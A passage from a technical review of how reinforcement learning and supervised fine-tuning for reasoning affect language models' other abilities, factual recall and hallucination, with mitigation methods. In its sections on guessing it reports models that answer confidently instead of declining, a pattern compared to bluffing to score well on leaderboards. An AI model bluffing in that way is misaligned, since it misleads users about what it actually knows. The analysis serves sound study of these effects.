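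*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) offers some support. It examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model solved only after RL. The base model solved all 29 when sampled 64 times on each. The problems are easy, though, and some attempts may have reached the right number through bad reasoning. Cheng and colleagues cite a study in which grading the reasoning as well as the answer changed this kind of comparison.

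*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, gives a theoretical argument for the same view. RL can only reinforce answers that the model produces, so a model that never produces a correct answer can't improve. This is true for a single problem taken alone, but whether the model ever solves it depends on how many attempts the developer allows, and practice on one problem can make success on another more likely.

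The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that most RL runs are too short. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a study in which longer training with periodic resets produced strategies that the base model hadn't shown.

Newer results suggest that each side is right about different problems. Cheng and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They found that RL most often raised the share of problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) but lowered the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts (pass@1024), especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a puzzle task that Qwen3-14B-Base rarely solved, RL raised both measures: pass@1 went up from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of puzzles solved at least once in 1,024 attempts went up from 34% to 51%. Shen and colleagues, using 64 attempts, similarly found that RL widened the range of logic and letter puzzles that models could solve but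 narrowed the range in mathematics and programming.

RL seems to expand the range of problems a model can solve mainly when the starting checkpoint almost never succeeds, and to narrow it when the checkpoint can already solve most problems given many attempts. The training mix also matters. On one set of programming problems, RL on mathematics alone and RL on mathematics plus programming moved Qwen's pass@1024 in opposite directions.

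How much it matters that a model can solve a narrower range of problems depends on how people use it. Someone who reads one answer is better off with a higher pass@1, but a developer who generates a thousand candidate programs and tests them all could be worse off.

### Why the results disagree

The experiments that favour RL start RL and SFT from the same checkpoint, and Shenfeld and colleagues also compare the two at equal gains. Harmon and colleagues could do neither in their survey, so they could easily have missed an advantage for RL.

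*RL's Razor* may also make SFT look worse than it is. Its mathematics traces came from DeepSeek-R1, and training lasted only one or two passes, so some of these runs may have stopped during the early dip that Ren and colleagues observed. The dip can't explain the losses Chen and colleagues measured, because their SFT answers came from an ordinary chat model.

RL may look better than it should because the runs were short. Chen and colleagues trained on about 12,000 MMLU questions twice in batches of 128, which is under 200 updates, whereas some of the runs that revealed temporal forgetting lasted thousands of updates. Length doesn't explain everything, because Cheng and colleagues saw mixed results after 200 updates, though each of those updates used 8,192 attempts.

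The studies also measure different things. Chen and colleagues average the loss over several tests, so an improvement on one can hide a decline on another. Temporal forgetting concerns individual problems, and pass@1024 includes solutions so rare that an ordinary test would miss them. A model could easily do well on the first measure and badly on the other two. Most of the tests give no credit for declining to answer, so they can't show whether RL makes a model guess more.

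The largest gap in the evidence is model size. The RL models in the two favourable papers have at most 8 billion weights, and Shenfeld and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion weights only for SFT. A fair test, which none of these experiments fully carries out, would involve training a large instruct model for thousands of RL updates, training a copy with SFT until its scores stopped recovering, and comparing both with the starting checkpoint question by question.

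## Effects on factual recall and on guessing

A model that can't recall a fact can either guess or answer "I don't know", so its score on a factual test depends on how many facts it can recall and how often it guesses when it can't. Reasoning tuning can affect recall and guessing differently. Reasoning before answering usually helps a model recall facts, but RL that rewards only correct answers can almost eliminate "I don't know" responses, at least in small models.

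### What an accuracy score hides

Suppose a tester asks a model the same 100 factual questions before and after tuning:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 / 60 = 33% |
| After tuning | 45 | 45 | 10 | 45 / 55 = 82% |

The tuned model's accuracy is five points higher, but it may not recall any more facts than before. It answers 30 more questions, which adds five right answers and 25 wrong ones. The totals would be the same if it guessed at 30 questions it used to decline and got one in six right.

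A tester can check this by rerunning the test and telling both models to answer every question. If one guess in six is right, each model will score about 47, and the apparent improvement in recall disappears. If the tuned model still scores higher, it probably recalls more.

Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In this example, the untuned model is better if a wrong answer does more than a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

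### Two laboratories, two measures

OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 are often cited as conflicting evidence. In the safety report for o3 and the smaller o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) compared both with an earlier reasoning model, o1, on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. OpenAI's "hallucination rate" appears to be the share of all questions a model got wrong, so the last two columns below are calculated from its figures.

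| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate as defined here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 83% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 100% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 99% |
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% |

On PersonQA, o3 gave more right answers than o1, but its wrong answers increased by even more, much as in the worked example. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, and said that finding out why would take more research.

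DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, seemed to improve. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured its accuracy on SimpleQA at 28.5%, compared with 23.8% for DeepSeek's chat model, DeepSeek-V3. On TriviaQA, a larger and easier set of trivia questions, R1 scored 79.0% and V3 scored 76.8%.

These results are compatible, because o3 was also more accurate than o1 on both tests. It gave more wrong answers too, but Yao and colleagues didn't count wrong answers separately from declined ones, so R1 may also have guessed more than V3.

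The o3 figures also can't show the effect of reasoning training, since o1 had already had it. A later OpenAI model shows that reasoning models don't have to guess this much. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini, which OpenAI describes as its successor. On SimpleQA, o4-mini declined 1% of questions and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 24% and 22%.

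### Does the training pipeline matter?

Yao and colleagues compared 12 reasoning models with versions that don't reason. They treated lower accuracy on factual questions as a sign of more hallucination, and graded the answers with another language model, Qwen3-32B. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Training | Models | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then RL | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
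| RL only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| SFT only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

The paper concludes that SFT followed by RL makes models more factual, and that either one alone tends to make them less so. But the researchers also used different kinds of comparison for different groups. Among the models trained with SFT followed by RL, they compared R1 and a small GLM model with chat models, which may have lost some recall in their own training. They compared Qwen3-32B with itself with reasoning switched off, which doesn't measure the effect of training. Only GLM-Z1-32B was compared with a base model, and it gained 0.6 points on SimpleQA and 2.7 on TriviaQA. The paper lists a base model as the comparison for every model in the other two groups. The ranking of pipelines could be right, but one like-for-like comparison is too little to establish it.

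Some of the RL-only losses also reflect reasoning that got stuck or final answers that contradicted it. DeepMath-Zero fell from 54.5% to 34.4% on TriviaQA. About 15% of its wrong answers came from traces that kept returning to the same flawed idea, and about 4% contradicted the trace before them. On a SimpleQA question about a line from the television series *House of the Dragon*, the model repeated an invented quotation until it ran out of space. If DeepMath-Zero would otherwise have answered all such TriviaQA questions correctly, these failures would explain about 12 of the 20 points it lost, though the real share is probably smaller.

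### Three tests of hallucination

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, reached a gloomier conclusion. They compared chat models with reasoning models from the same families and found much more hallucination in the reasoning models on all three of their tests. Each test defines hallucination in its own way:

- TruthfulQA asks questions that tempt a model to repeat popular falsehoods. The rate is the share of answers that a judge model considers untruthful.
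- HalluQA works the same way in Chinese.
- HaluEval-QA offers two answers to a question, one of them false. The rate is the share of questions on which the model picks the false one.

DeepSeek's models did worse on all three measures after reasoning training. The share of untruthful answers rose from 47% for V3 to 55% for R1 on TruthfulQA, and from 41% to 49% on HalluQA. The error rate on HaluEval-QA rose from 29% to 48%. R1 may therefore recall more obscure facts than V3 but also repeat more popular misconceptions.

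The figures for smaller models are harder to believe. QwQ-32B and the R1-Distill models answered only 12% to 34% of HaluEval-QA questions correctly, well below chance. The grader probably couldn't parse many of their answers, as with the near-zero HaluEval scores that Huan and colleagues reported. The R1-Distill model with 7 billion weights also scored just 7% on TruthfulQA and 3% on HalluQA, possibly for the same reason.

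Li and Ng's own results also include a counterexample, in which OpenAI's o1 did better than the chat model GPT-4o on all three tests. Reasoning training therefore doesn't have the same effect on every model.

### How reasoning helps a model recall facts

A question such as who the tenth king of Nepal was leaves nothing to work out, so it isn't obvious why reasoning should help. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) investigated this with models whose reasoning could be switched on and off, sampling up to 100 answers to each question. Reasoning raised the share of questions that a model answered correctly at least once, nearly doubling it in some cases for Qwen3-32B on a corrected version of SimpleQA.

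Part of the benefit came just from writing more text. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 20.6% of the SimpleQA questions right on the first attempt with reasoning off, and about 28% with it on. When the researchers replaced its reasoning traces with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, it still scored 26.2%. Writing the phrase once helped less, so the model seems to use the extra tokens for computation that doesn't appear in the text. Beyond a certain length, more filler made results worse.

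The facts in the trace help too. Without reasoning, Gemini named the wrong king of Nepal, but it answered correctly after listing the kings in order. The researchers took the facts from such traces, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning over many attempts.

Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helps most with obscure facts and with questions that reverse the usual order, such as asking which band played its first gig at a certain club instead of where the band played its first gig. The strongest models had stored obscure facts almost as often as popular ones, but their recall of obscure facts was often more than 25 points lower.

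### Does tuning improve recall as well?

Switching reasoning on and off doesn't show whether training a model to reason helps it recall facts. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, tested this more directly by comparing eight pairs of released models. The reasoning version usually recalled more than the chat version. On questions about medical codes, DeepSeek-R1 beat V3 by 23.7 points, but the gap shrank to 7.5 points when the prompt told both models to work down from the chapter to the range of codes and then to the code itself. V3 evidently had much of the knowledge already but didn't retrieve it effectively without that instruction.

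The released models differ in many respects, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They collected questions that Qwen3-8B-Instruct had failed three times in a row. They trained the model on the questions whose answers probably never appeared in its pretraining data, then tested it on the ones whose answers probably appeared often. The two sets covered different kinds of facts, so the training couldn't have taught the model the test answers.

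| Training | Test questions now answered correctly |
|---|---|
| SFT on the correct answers | 1.0% |
| SFT on the model's own correct attempts, collected once | 2.4% |
| SFT on its own correct attempts, collected anew for each batch | 9.6% |
| RL (GRPO) | 10.1% |

This fits earlier evidence that a model benefits from practising on text it has just written. However, the training questions were about facts the model had probably never seen, so many of the rewarded attempts must have been lucky guesses. Rewarding these could teach a model to guess, and the paper doesn't report how many wrong answers replaced refusals.

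Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B with RL on TriviaQA. The share of its answers that exactly matched the reference rose by 27.1 points, but much of that came from better formatting. When another model extracted the answer first, the gain was 9.9 points, from 60.1% to 70.0%. Recall improved by 4.2 points on questions from Google searches and by a statistically insignificant 0.6 points on SimpleQA. Here too, the model earned no reward for declining to answer, and the researchers noticed that the tuned model sometimes just guessed better after brief reasoning.

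Both experiments used RL on factual questions, but most reasoning models are trained on mathematics and programming. The evidence that this second kind of training improves recall comes from comparing finished models.

SFT on another model's traces seems to help recall less. On the medical codes, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 37.5%, about the same as the Qwen chat model and well below the 48.2% of the reasoning model Qwen had developed from the same base. In 80% of the 40 wrong answers that Zhang and colleagues read, the distilled model wrote things like "wait" but never really gave up its first idea. It had apparently learned to write as if it were correcting itself without learning to try other answers. This weaker search could also contribute to the losses that Harmon and colleagues found in the knowledge and culture categories for models trained this way.

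### Why a tuned model might guess more

The simplest explanation for the guessing is that RL on final answers usually gives no reward for "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that developers optimise models for leaderboards whose tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so the models learn to guess when unsure, like students bluffing in an exam.

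Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested the effect of such a reward directly in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They used RL on final answers to tune four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Before and after training, they gave the models unanswerable questions and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. Deleting the price of a pack from the pens problem, for example, would make it unanswerable. They define hallucination as answering such a question anyway.

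All four models declined less often after RL. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models declined 0% or 1% after training. The drop extended to factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. The experiment is the best evidence that reasoning tuning itself can make models guess more, because it compares each model with its own starting checkpoint. But the questions were flawed, so it doesn't show how often a model will guess at an ordinary fact it can't recall.

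Errors in the reasoning trace are another possible cause. RL on final answers doesn't penalise a false statement in a trace that ends correctly, so it does little to prevent such statements. Gekhman and colleagues used a web search to check the facts in Gemini's traces on SimpleQA questions. When every fact in a trace was correct, 41% of final answers were right, compared with 26% when at least one was false. Part of this gap exists because hard questions lead to both more false statements in the trace and more wrong answers. The gap shrank but didn't disappear when the researchers compared traces for the same question.

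Li and Ng examined 200 questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 didn't, and found that most of R1's failures began with a wrong step. They didn't examine questions that only R1 got right, so this doesn't show that R1's reasoning did more harm than good. They also point out that a model that always gives the same wrong answer never gets a reward, so RL doesn't correct the error. This explains how confident errors can remain after RL, but not why RL would create new ones.

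Tuning may also weaken the link between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Yao and colleagues asked each TriviaQA question ten times and measured confidence as the share of answers that agreed with the most common one. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.146 to 0.120 in GLM-Z1-32B, which had SFT and then RL. It rose from 0.114 to 0.156 in DeepMath-Zero, which had only RL, and from 0.110 to 0.183 in Qwen3-14B, which had only SFT. A program that withholds an answer when repeated attempts disagree would therefore catch fewer of the mistakes made by DeepMath-Zero and Qwen3-14B.

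These results cover only four models. The paper also says that the models' internal states lost information about uncertainty, but nine of the ten accuracies it gives for that test equal the TriviaQA scores in its main results. This looks like an error in the table, so the claim needs better evidence.

Readers can't rely on a model's tone to spot the guesses. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of language models in general, reports that 75% of wrong answers expressed no doubt. Answers that did express doubt were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for those that didn't.

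### Training a model to decline

Shi and colleagues reduced guessing on their unanswerable questions by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarding the model for declining those. The table compares ordinary RL with RL on this mixture.

| Model | Unanswerable word problems declined | Unanswerable factual questions declined | GSM8K accuracy | AMC 2023 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
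| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The three larger models learned to decline unanswerable problems, but lost some accuracy in mathematics. The loss looks largest on AMC, but that test has only 40 problems. The smallest model learned to decline only when 30% of the problems in the training mixture were unanswerable. When the share was 50%, average accuracy in mathematics fell by about ten points for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama.

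The 99% in the table may be misleadingly high. All the answerable questions in the evaluation were mathematical, so a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to every factual question would get a perfect score on the factual test. The model also gets no reward for declining a problem that has an answer, however little it knows about the problem, so it learns to notice flawed questions, which isn't quite the same as learning to admit ignorance.

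Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, reward ignorance more directly. Their method gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If p is the chance that a guess is right, the expected reward for guessing is

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

For this to exceed the 1 point for declining, p must be above two-thirds. The method also gives a bonus of up to 1 point, based on the share of facts in the trace that another model can verify against a knowledge base.

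The researchers tried it on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, along with several alternatives. They tested each version on 300 SimpleQA questions, and their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Version | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning model | 5 | 234 | 61 | 79% |
| SFT | 23 | 250 | 27 | 90% |
| DPO | 12 | 264 | 24 | 92% |
| TruthRL, another RL method | 4 | 183 | 113 | 62% |
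| KnowRL | 5 | 173 | 122 | 59% |

After KnowRL, the model declined 61 more questions and gave 61 fewer wrong answers, but it got no more right. The method changed what the model does when it doesn't know an answer, without improving recall. SFT, by contrast, produced more right answers but also more wrong ones. Even after KnowRL, the model answered 178 questions and got five right, so it was still far from declining every question where its chance of being right was below two-thirds.

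The effect on reasoning was too small to measure reliably. KnowRL lowered this model's GPQA score from 40.9% to 36.9% and raised its 2025 AIME score from 30.0% to 33.3%, a difference of one problem. KnowRL raised both scores for Skywork-OR1-7B, which had already been trained with RL. On SimpleQA, Skywork-OR1-7B gave 48 fewer wrong answers and one fewer right answer after KnowRL.

### Rewarding correct steps

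Li and Ng's method, FSPO, targets false statements in the trace. During RL, a small checking model compares each sentence with passages from Wikipedia. Training makes a sentence less likely if the passages contradict it, even when the final answer is right, and more likely if they support it, even when the final answer is wrong. The training data consisted of about 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 factual questions that require several steps.

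| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Before | After FSPO |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers on TruthfulQA | 38.2% | 58.4% |
| Correct choices on HaluEval-QA | 48.0% | 83.0% |
| Truthful answers on HalluQA | 39.5% | 52.0% |
| GSM8K | 65.2% | 89.5% |
| MATH-500 | 35.7% | 75.5% |

Much of this improvement could come from ordinary RL, which teaches a base model to reason and to answer in the right form. Li and Ng therefore also trained the model on the same data with a reward for final answers only. FSPO did better on both MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA throughout training, so checking the steps seems to help, and it didn't reduce the model's reasoning ability in this experiment. With 8,000 factual training questions instead of 2,000, however, the model scored lower on MATH-500 and no better on HaluEval-QA.

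FSPO should make a model's reasoning more accurate, but it gives no reward for declining to answer, so training still favors guessing when the model lacks the relevant facts.

Checking facts can also help without any retraining. Gekhman and colleagues estimated that Gemini's accuracy on the SimpleQA questions would rise from 27.9% to 31.3% if it used only reasoning traces in which a web search had confirmed every fact. However, a developer who can search the web for every fact may prefer to look up the answer directly.

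### Current hallucination rates

Leading models still differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, uses its own factual test, AA-Omniscience, to measure the hallucination rate as defined here. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), it reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high reasoning effort, and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also at maximum effort.

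These are finished products that differ in pretraining, rewards and effort settings, so the rates can't show how much reasoning tuning contributed to the guessing. A low rate doesn't imply good recall either, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

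## Training choices that reduce the losses

How much a model loses depends on how developers train it as well as on what they train it for. A lower learning rate is the easiest change to try, and in most experiments it preserved far more of the model's other abilities and knowledge than it gave up in reasoning improvement. Other methods help in particular cases, but they usually give up more of the reasoning improvement or have less evidence behind them, and none reliably prevents the whole loss.

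### Lower the learning rate

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, trained three models with 3 to 4 billion weights on MedCalc, a set of about 10,000 medical calculations with written working. They averaged each model's scores on tests of instruction following, school mathematics and, for two of the models, programming. The table compares a low learning rate (1×10⁻⁶) with a high one (5×10⁻⁶), for ordinary SFT and for four methods meant to protect old abilities. All figures are percentages.

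| Training | Medical task, low rate | Other abilities, low rate | Medical task, high rate | Other abilities, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| TALR | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |
| Penalty on weight changes | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 39.5 |
| LoRA | 18.1 | 49.0 | 26.6 | 48.3 |
| Averaging with the starting weights | 19.8 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 64.4 |

With ordinary SFT, cutting the learning rate to a fifth lowered the medical score by 2.4 points but reduced the loss on other tasks by 31 points. An earlier checkpoint at the higher rate might have lost less, because training ran for 20 passes over the data and the researchers chose the checkpoint with the best medical score.

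Lin and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. For a fixed gain G on the new task, they derive a limit on how much worse the model can get at predicting old material:

loss ≤ k₁G + k₂G²λ

Here λ is the size of each step, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but not the first, so they can't guarantee that nothing is lost. The formula gives only an upper limit, and the real loss may be well below it.

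The same theory implies that the largest safe step shrinks with the square root of the number of "hard" tokens per example, those the model gives a low probability, so four times as many would halve it. An experiment on classifying shopping searches fits this. The high learning rate did about as well as the low one when the training answers were bare labels, but the low rate was clearly better when they included reasoning. Reasoning tuning may therefore need a low rate more than most training does.

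The learning rate can also be too low. When Lin and colleagues trained a programming model on 395,000 mathematics examples, a rate of 5×10⁻⁶ worked best, while 5×10⁻⁷ limited its mathematics performance. Low rates can also make training take longer. On MedCalc, Gemma 3 4B needed about twelve passes through the training data to reach its best score at the low rate.

Chen and colleagues had less success with this approach. Training at their lower learning rate (10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴) never reached the same score on the new task, even after ten passes through the data. Their training text may explain the difference. These runs used correct answers generated by the starting checkpoint, which already gave such text high probability, so each example changes the model little and a low rate makes the change even smaller.

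*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* revisits Chen and colleagues' worst SFT result, from training Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU questions. With a different learning rate and batch size, SFT matched the gain from RL with essentially no loss. The researchers had to reconstruct some of the original settings, but the result makes it hard to blame all of the original loss on SFT itself.

Training Qwen2.5-7B to call software tools produced a similar pattern. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, the model scored 9.27 points higher on its other abilities and 1.03 points lower on the tool test, a difference of one example out of 97. Smaller batches help because the model gets more updates from the same number of passes through the data, which makes up for the smaller size of each update.

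A developer can apply this by trying several learning rates and batch sizes, adding each run's gain on the new task to its change in average score on old ones, and choosing the run with the highest total. A small sample of questions is usually enough to test old abilities for this choice, which limits the computation the search needs.

None of these experiments used traces thousands of tokens long. With such traces, performance often dips before it recovers, and a low learning rate could make the dip last longer. A developer who lowers the rate should therefore allow more updates before judging the result.

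### Give surprising tokens less weight

If hard tokens do most of the damage, training could pay less attention to them. Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting (TALR), which Lin and colleagues propose, multiplies each token's loss by a weight:

w = max(p^(1/τ), 0.01)

Here p is the probability the model gives the token, and τ is the median of the average losses of the examples in the current batch. If τ is 0.5, a token with a probability of 90% gets a weight of 0.81. A token with a probability of 5% would get 0.0025, but the floor raises this to 0.01. In ordinary SFT the second token adds about 28 times as much to the loss as the first, but under TALR it adds only about a third as much as the first. As the model learns, hard tokens become more probable and their weights rise.

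At the high learning rate, TALR reduced the loss in other abilities by 12 points but lowered medical performance by 1.7 points. Lowering the learning rate reduced that loss much more, with a similar drop in medical performance. At the low rate, adding TALR preserved only another 2.5 points of other abilities on average and lowered medical performance by 3.3 points. It worked poorly for Qwen3-4B, whose medical score fell by six points while its other abilities improved by 0.4. TALR makes most sense for a developer who needs a high rate to learn the new task.

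The method is sensitive to τ. When Lin and colleagues fixed it at 1, Qwen3-4B's medical score reached only 21.7%, compared with 58.3% when τ varied with the batch. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses TALR as a baseline, keeps the batch-dependent τ and the floor of 0.01.

Hard tokens can also be what the developer wants to teach. In one MedCalc example, the model gave a low probability to the number in a drug conversion factor, which it needed to learn. In reasoning tuning, a word such as "Wait" at the start of a correction might likewise be both improbable and necessary to learn. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* tries to avoid this problem by reducing the weight of tokens where the model's prediction is confident and keeping the weight high where it is uncertain. A model that has not been trained on the conversion factor would probably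 make an uncertain prediction there, so it could still learn the number from the example.

### Use text closer to the model's own

Chen and colleagues tested the simplest way to reduce the losses, which is to sample new answers from the model at the start of each training pass and keep the correct ones. This takes extra computing time, and the model can't learn from problems it never solves.

When the model can't yet solve a problem, it can reword a teacher's solution in its own style. The best evidence for this comes from the safety training of s1.1-7B, where rewording prevented much of the loss in mathematics. A reworded solution may omit a step or introduce a mistake, so it needs checking.

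On-policy distillation doesn't require the model to solve the problem first. The student model writes an answer, and a teacher model reads it and gives its own probabilities for each next token. Training then minimises

loss = Σ KL(teacher‖student)

over all the positions in the student's answer. In the pens problem, the student might write "18 ÷ 3 = 6 packs, and 6 + 4". After "and 6", the teacher would give "×" a high probability, so training makes "×" more likely there. It hardly changes the words before it, which the teacher also finds likely. In the small comparison described earlier, this kind of training preserved more of the model's old performance than SFT did.

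Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which Shenfeld and other researchers proposed in 2026, does without a separate teacher. The teacher is a copy of the student with a worked solution in its prompt. The student has to answer without seeing the solution. After each update, the teacher's weights move a small way towards the student's:

new teacher = (1 − α) × old teacher + α × student

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* compared SDFT with SFT by training a model on chemistry questions and then on tool calls. With the original settings, the SFT model reached 64.3% on tool calls but lost most of its chemistry skill, while the SDFT model kept both skills. When the tool-call training used a lower learning rate and smaller batches, the SFT model kept its chemistry skill about as well as the SDFT model did.

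SDFT was less sensitive to the choice of settings, though its most aggressive settings also caused a large loss of old abilities for a small extra gain. It therefore seems most useful to developers who can't try many settings, but each run is slower because it involves writing and scoring an answer for every example. The tasks were chemistry, tool use and law, so the comparison provides little evidence about long reasoning traces. A weak model may also be a poor teacher, because it has to be able to use the worked solution in its prompt.

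### Mix in general data

Another way to protect a model's old abilities is to keep training it on them, which researchers call replay. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 on human feedback, it did this by mixing in updates on pretraining text. It is hard to decide how much of this training each ability needs.

Phan and colleagues designed a method called RECAP to adjust the mixture during RL. For every task, it compares the average loss over a recent stretch of training with the average over the stretch before:

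priority = (earlier loss / recent loss) + spread / (earlier loss + recent loss)

The spread measures how much the loss fluctuates. RECAP then gives each of the K tasks the weight

weight = K × exp(priority / T) / Σ exp(priority / T)

where the sum covers all the tasks and T is normally 5. A task that the model has finished learning, such as putting answers in the right format, has a steady loss and a priority of about 1. A task that is still improving or fluctuating gets more.

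Phan and colleagues used RECAP to train the image-reading model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on reasoning problems while replaying data on locating objects and reading text in images. LISA tests whether a model can mark an object in an image, OCRBench v2 tests whether it can read text in one, and the other two columns show results on mathematics tests.

| Training | LISA | OCRBench v2 | MathVision | MathVerse |
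|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 65.1 | 39.5 | 9.5 | 26.3 |
| Reasoning only | 57.6 | 38.6 | 24.9 | 40.7 |
| Equal replay | 65.2 | 38.1 | 22.1 | 36.1 |
| Equal replay and KL penalty | 65.1 | 39.6 | 18.4 | 34.0 |
| RECAP | 67.2 | 39.7 | 25.1 | 40.8 |

Replay with equal weights restored the model's score on LISA but reduced its gains in mathematics. RECAP did better than equal-weight replay on all four tests and kept the full gain in mathematics. But replaying data for an ability doesn't guarantee that the model will fully keep that ability. Equal-weight replay included reading data, and the reading score still fell slightly.

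It isn't clear that the reweighting explains RECAP's advantage. Late in training, the reasoning task had a fluctuation term of about 0.3 and the format task had almost none. With T at 5, priorities of 1.3 and 1 give weights only 6% apart. The weights can differ more early in training, but this is a small adjustment to account for a lead of almost five points on MathVerse.

The formula can also lead RECAP to give less weight to an ability that is getting worse. If the loss on an old task rises from 1 to 1.25, the first term falls to 0.8 and the second adds about 0.08. The total of 0.88 is lower than the priority of a task the model has already mastered.

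The model's reasoning traces were also unusually short, averaging 67 words with reasoning data alone and 27 with RECAP. A text model that writes thousands of tokens might respond differently to a mixture with so much direct-answer data.

Thede and colleagues found no consistent benefit from general data when they tuned text models. When they replaced their legal training data with Tülu 3, a large general-purpose collection, the models followed output formats and handled reworded questions better, but lost slightly more in mathematics and reasoning and became more likely to fulfil unsafe requests. Removing the general half of the legal mixture also had mixed effects.

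These findings are compatible because the two groups used general data differently. Phan and colleagues chose data that exercised the abilities they wanted to protect and added it to the reasoning problems. Thede and colleagues replaced one set of replies with another, and both sets came from outside the models. Tülu 3 is new material for a Gemma or Qwen model to imitate, so training on it can also cause forgetting. A developer who tries replay should choose data that exercises the abilities at risk and, where possible, use answers generated by the starting checkpoint.

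### Limit how far the weights or answers can move

**KL penalties.** Lin and colleagues added a weak KL penalty (with a coefficient of 0.001) to SFT, and it made almost no difference at three learning rates. Chen and colleagues tried a penalty 50 times as strong in RL, and it rarely made a difference either. In Phan and colleagues' experiment, adding a penalty improved reading by 1.5 points with equal replay and not at all with LISA, while mathematics scores fell by two to four points. Penalising changes to the weights themselves (third row of the MedCalc table) also had little effect.

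LoRA, a low-rank training method, adds the product of two small matrices to each original weight matrix. The rank, which is their shared dimension, limits how complicated the change can be. Thede and colleagues varied the rank and found that higher ranks improved performance on legal tasks but increased forgetting, and that no rank they tested avoided the trade-off.

The MedCalc results probably make LoRA look worse than it is. Medical scores rose with the learning rate for all three models, which suggests even the high rate was too low for LoRA. Gemma's general score was 12.41% at both rates even though its medical score changed a lot, so the general score may reflect a formatting failure or a mistake in the table. Excluding Gemma, LoRA at the high rate kept general performance at 66%, compared with 44% for ordinary SFT, but its medical score was only about 21%.

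LoRA worked much better for adding refusals to models that could already reason. Learning to refuse may need only a small change to the weights, whereas learning to reason at length may need a larger one.

**Averaging the weights.** A developer can also tune the model normally and then blend the result with the starting checkpoint:

merged weights = (1 − a) × starting weights + a × tuned weights

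Averaging gives the original model at a = 0 and the tuned one at a = 1. It takes no further training, so a developer can try many values of a with little compute. But it undoes part of every change, useful or harmful. On MedCalc at the high learning rate, it recovered 26 points on other abilities but lost 16 on the medical task. Ordinary SFT at the low learning rate did better on both.

Thede and colleagues used a merging variant called TIES, set to keep only the largest tenth of the weight changes before merging, and found the same trade-off. The closer the merged model was to the tuned one, the better it did in law and the more it forgot. Harmon and colleagues surveyed released models and concluded that merging doesn't reliably reduce forgetting.

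Earlier work was more encouraging. According to Harmon and colleagues, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* showed that human-feedback training caused forgetting and that averaging reduced it. This is consistent with the finding by Thede and colleagues that merged models forgot less but also learned less.

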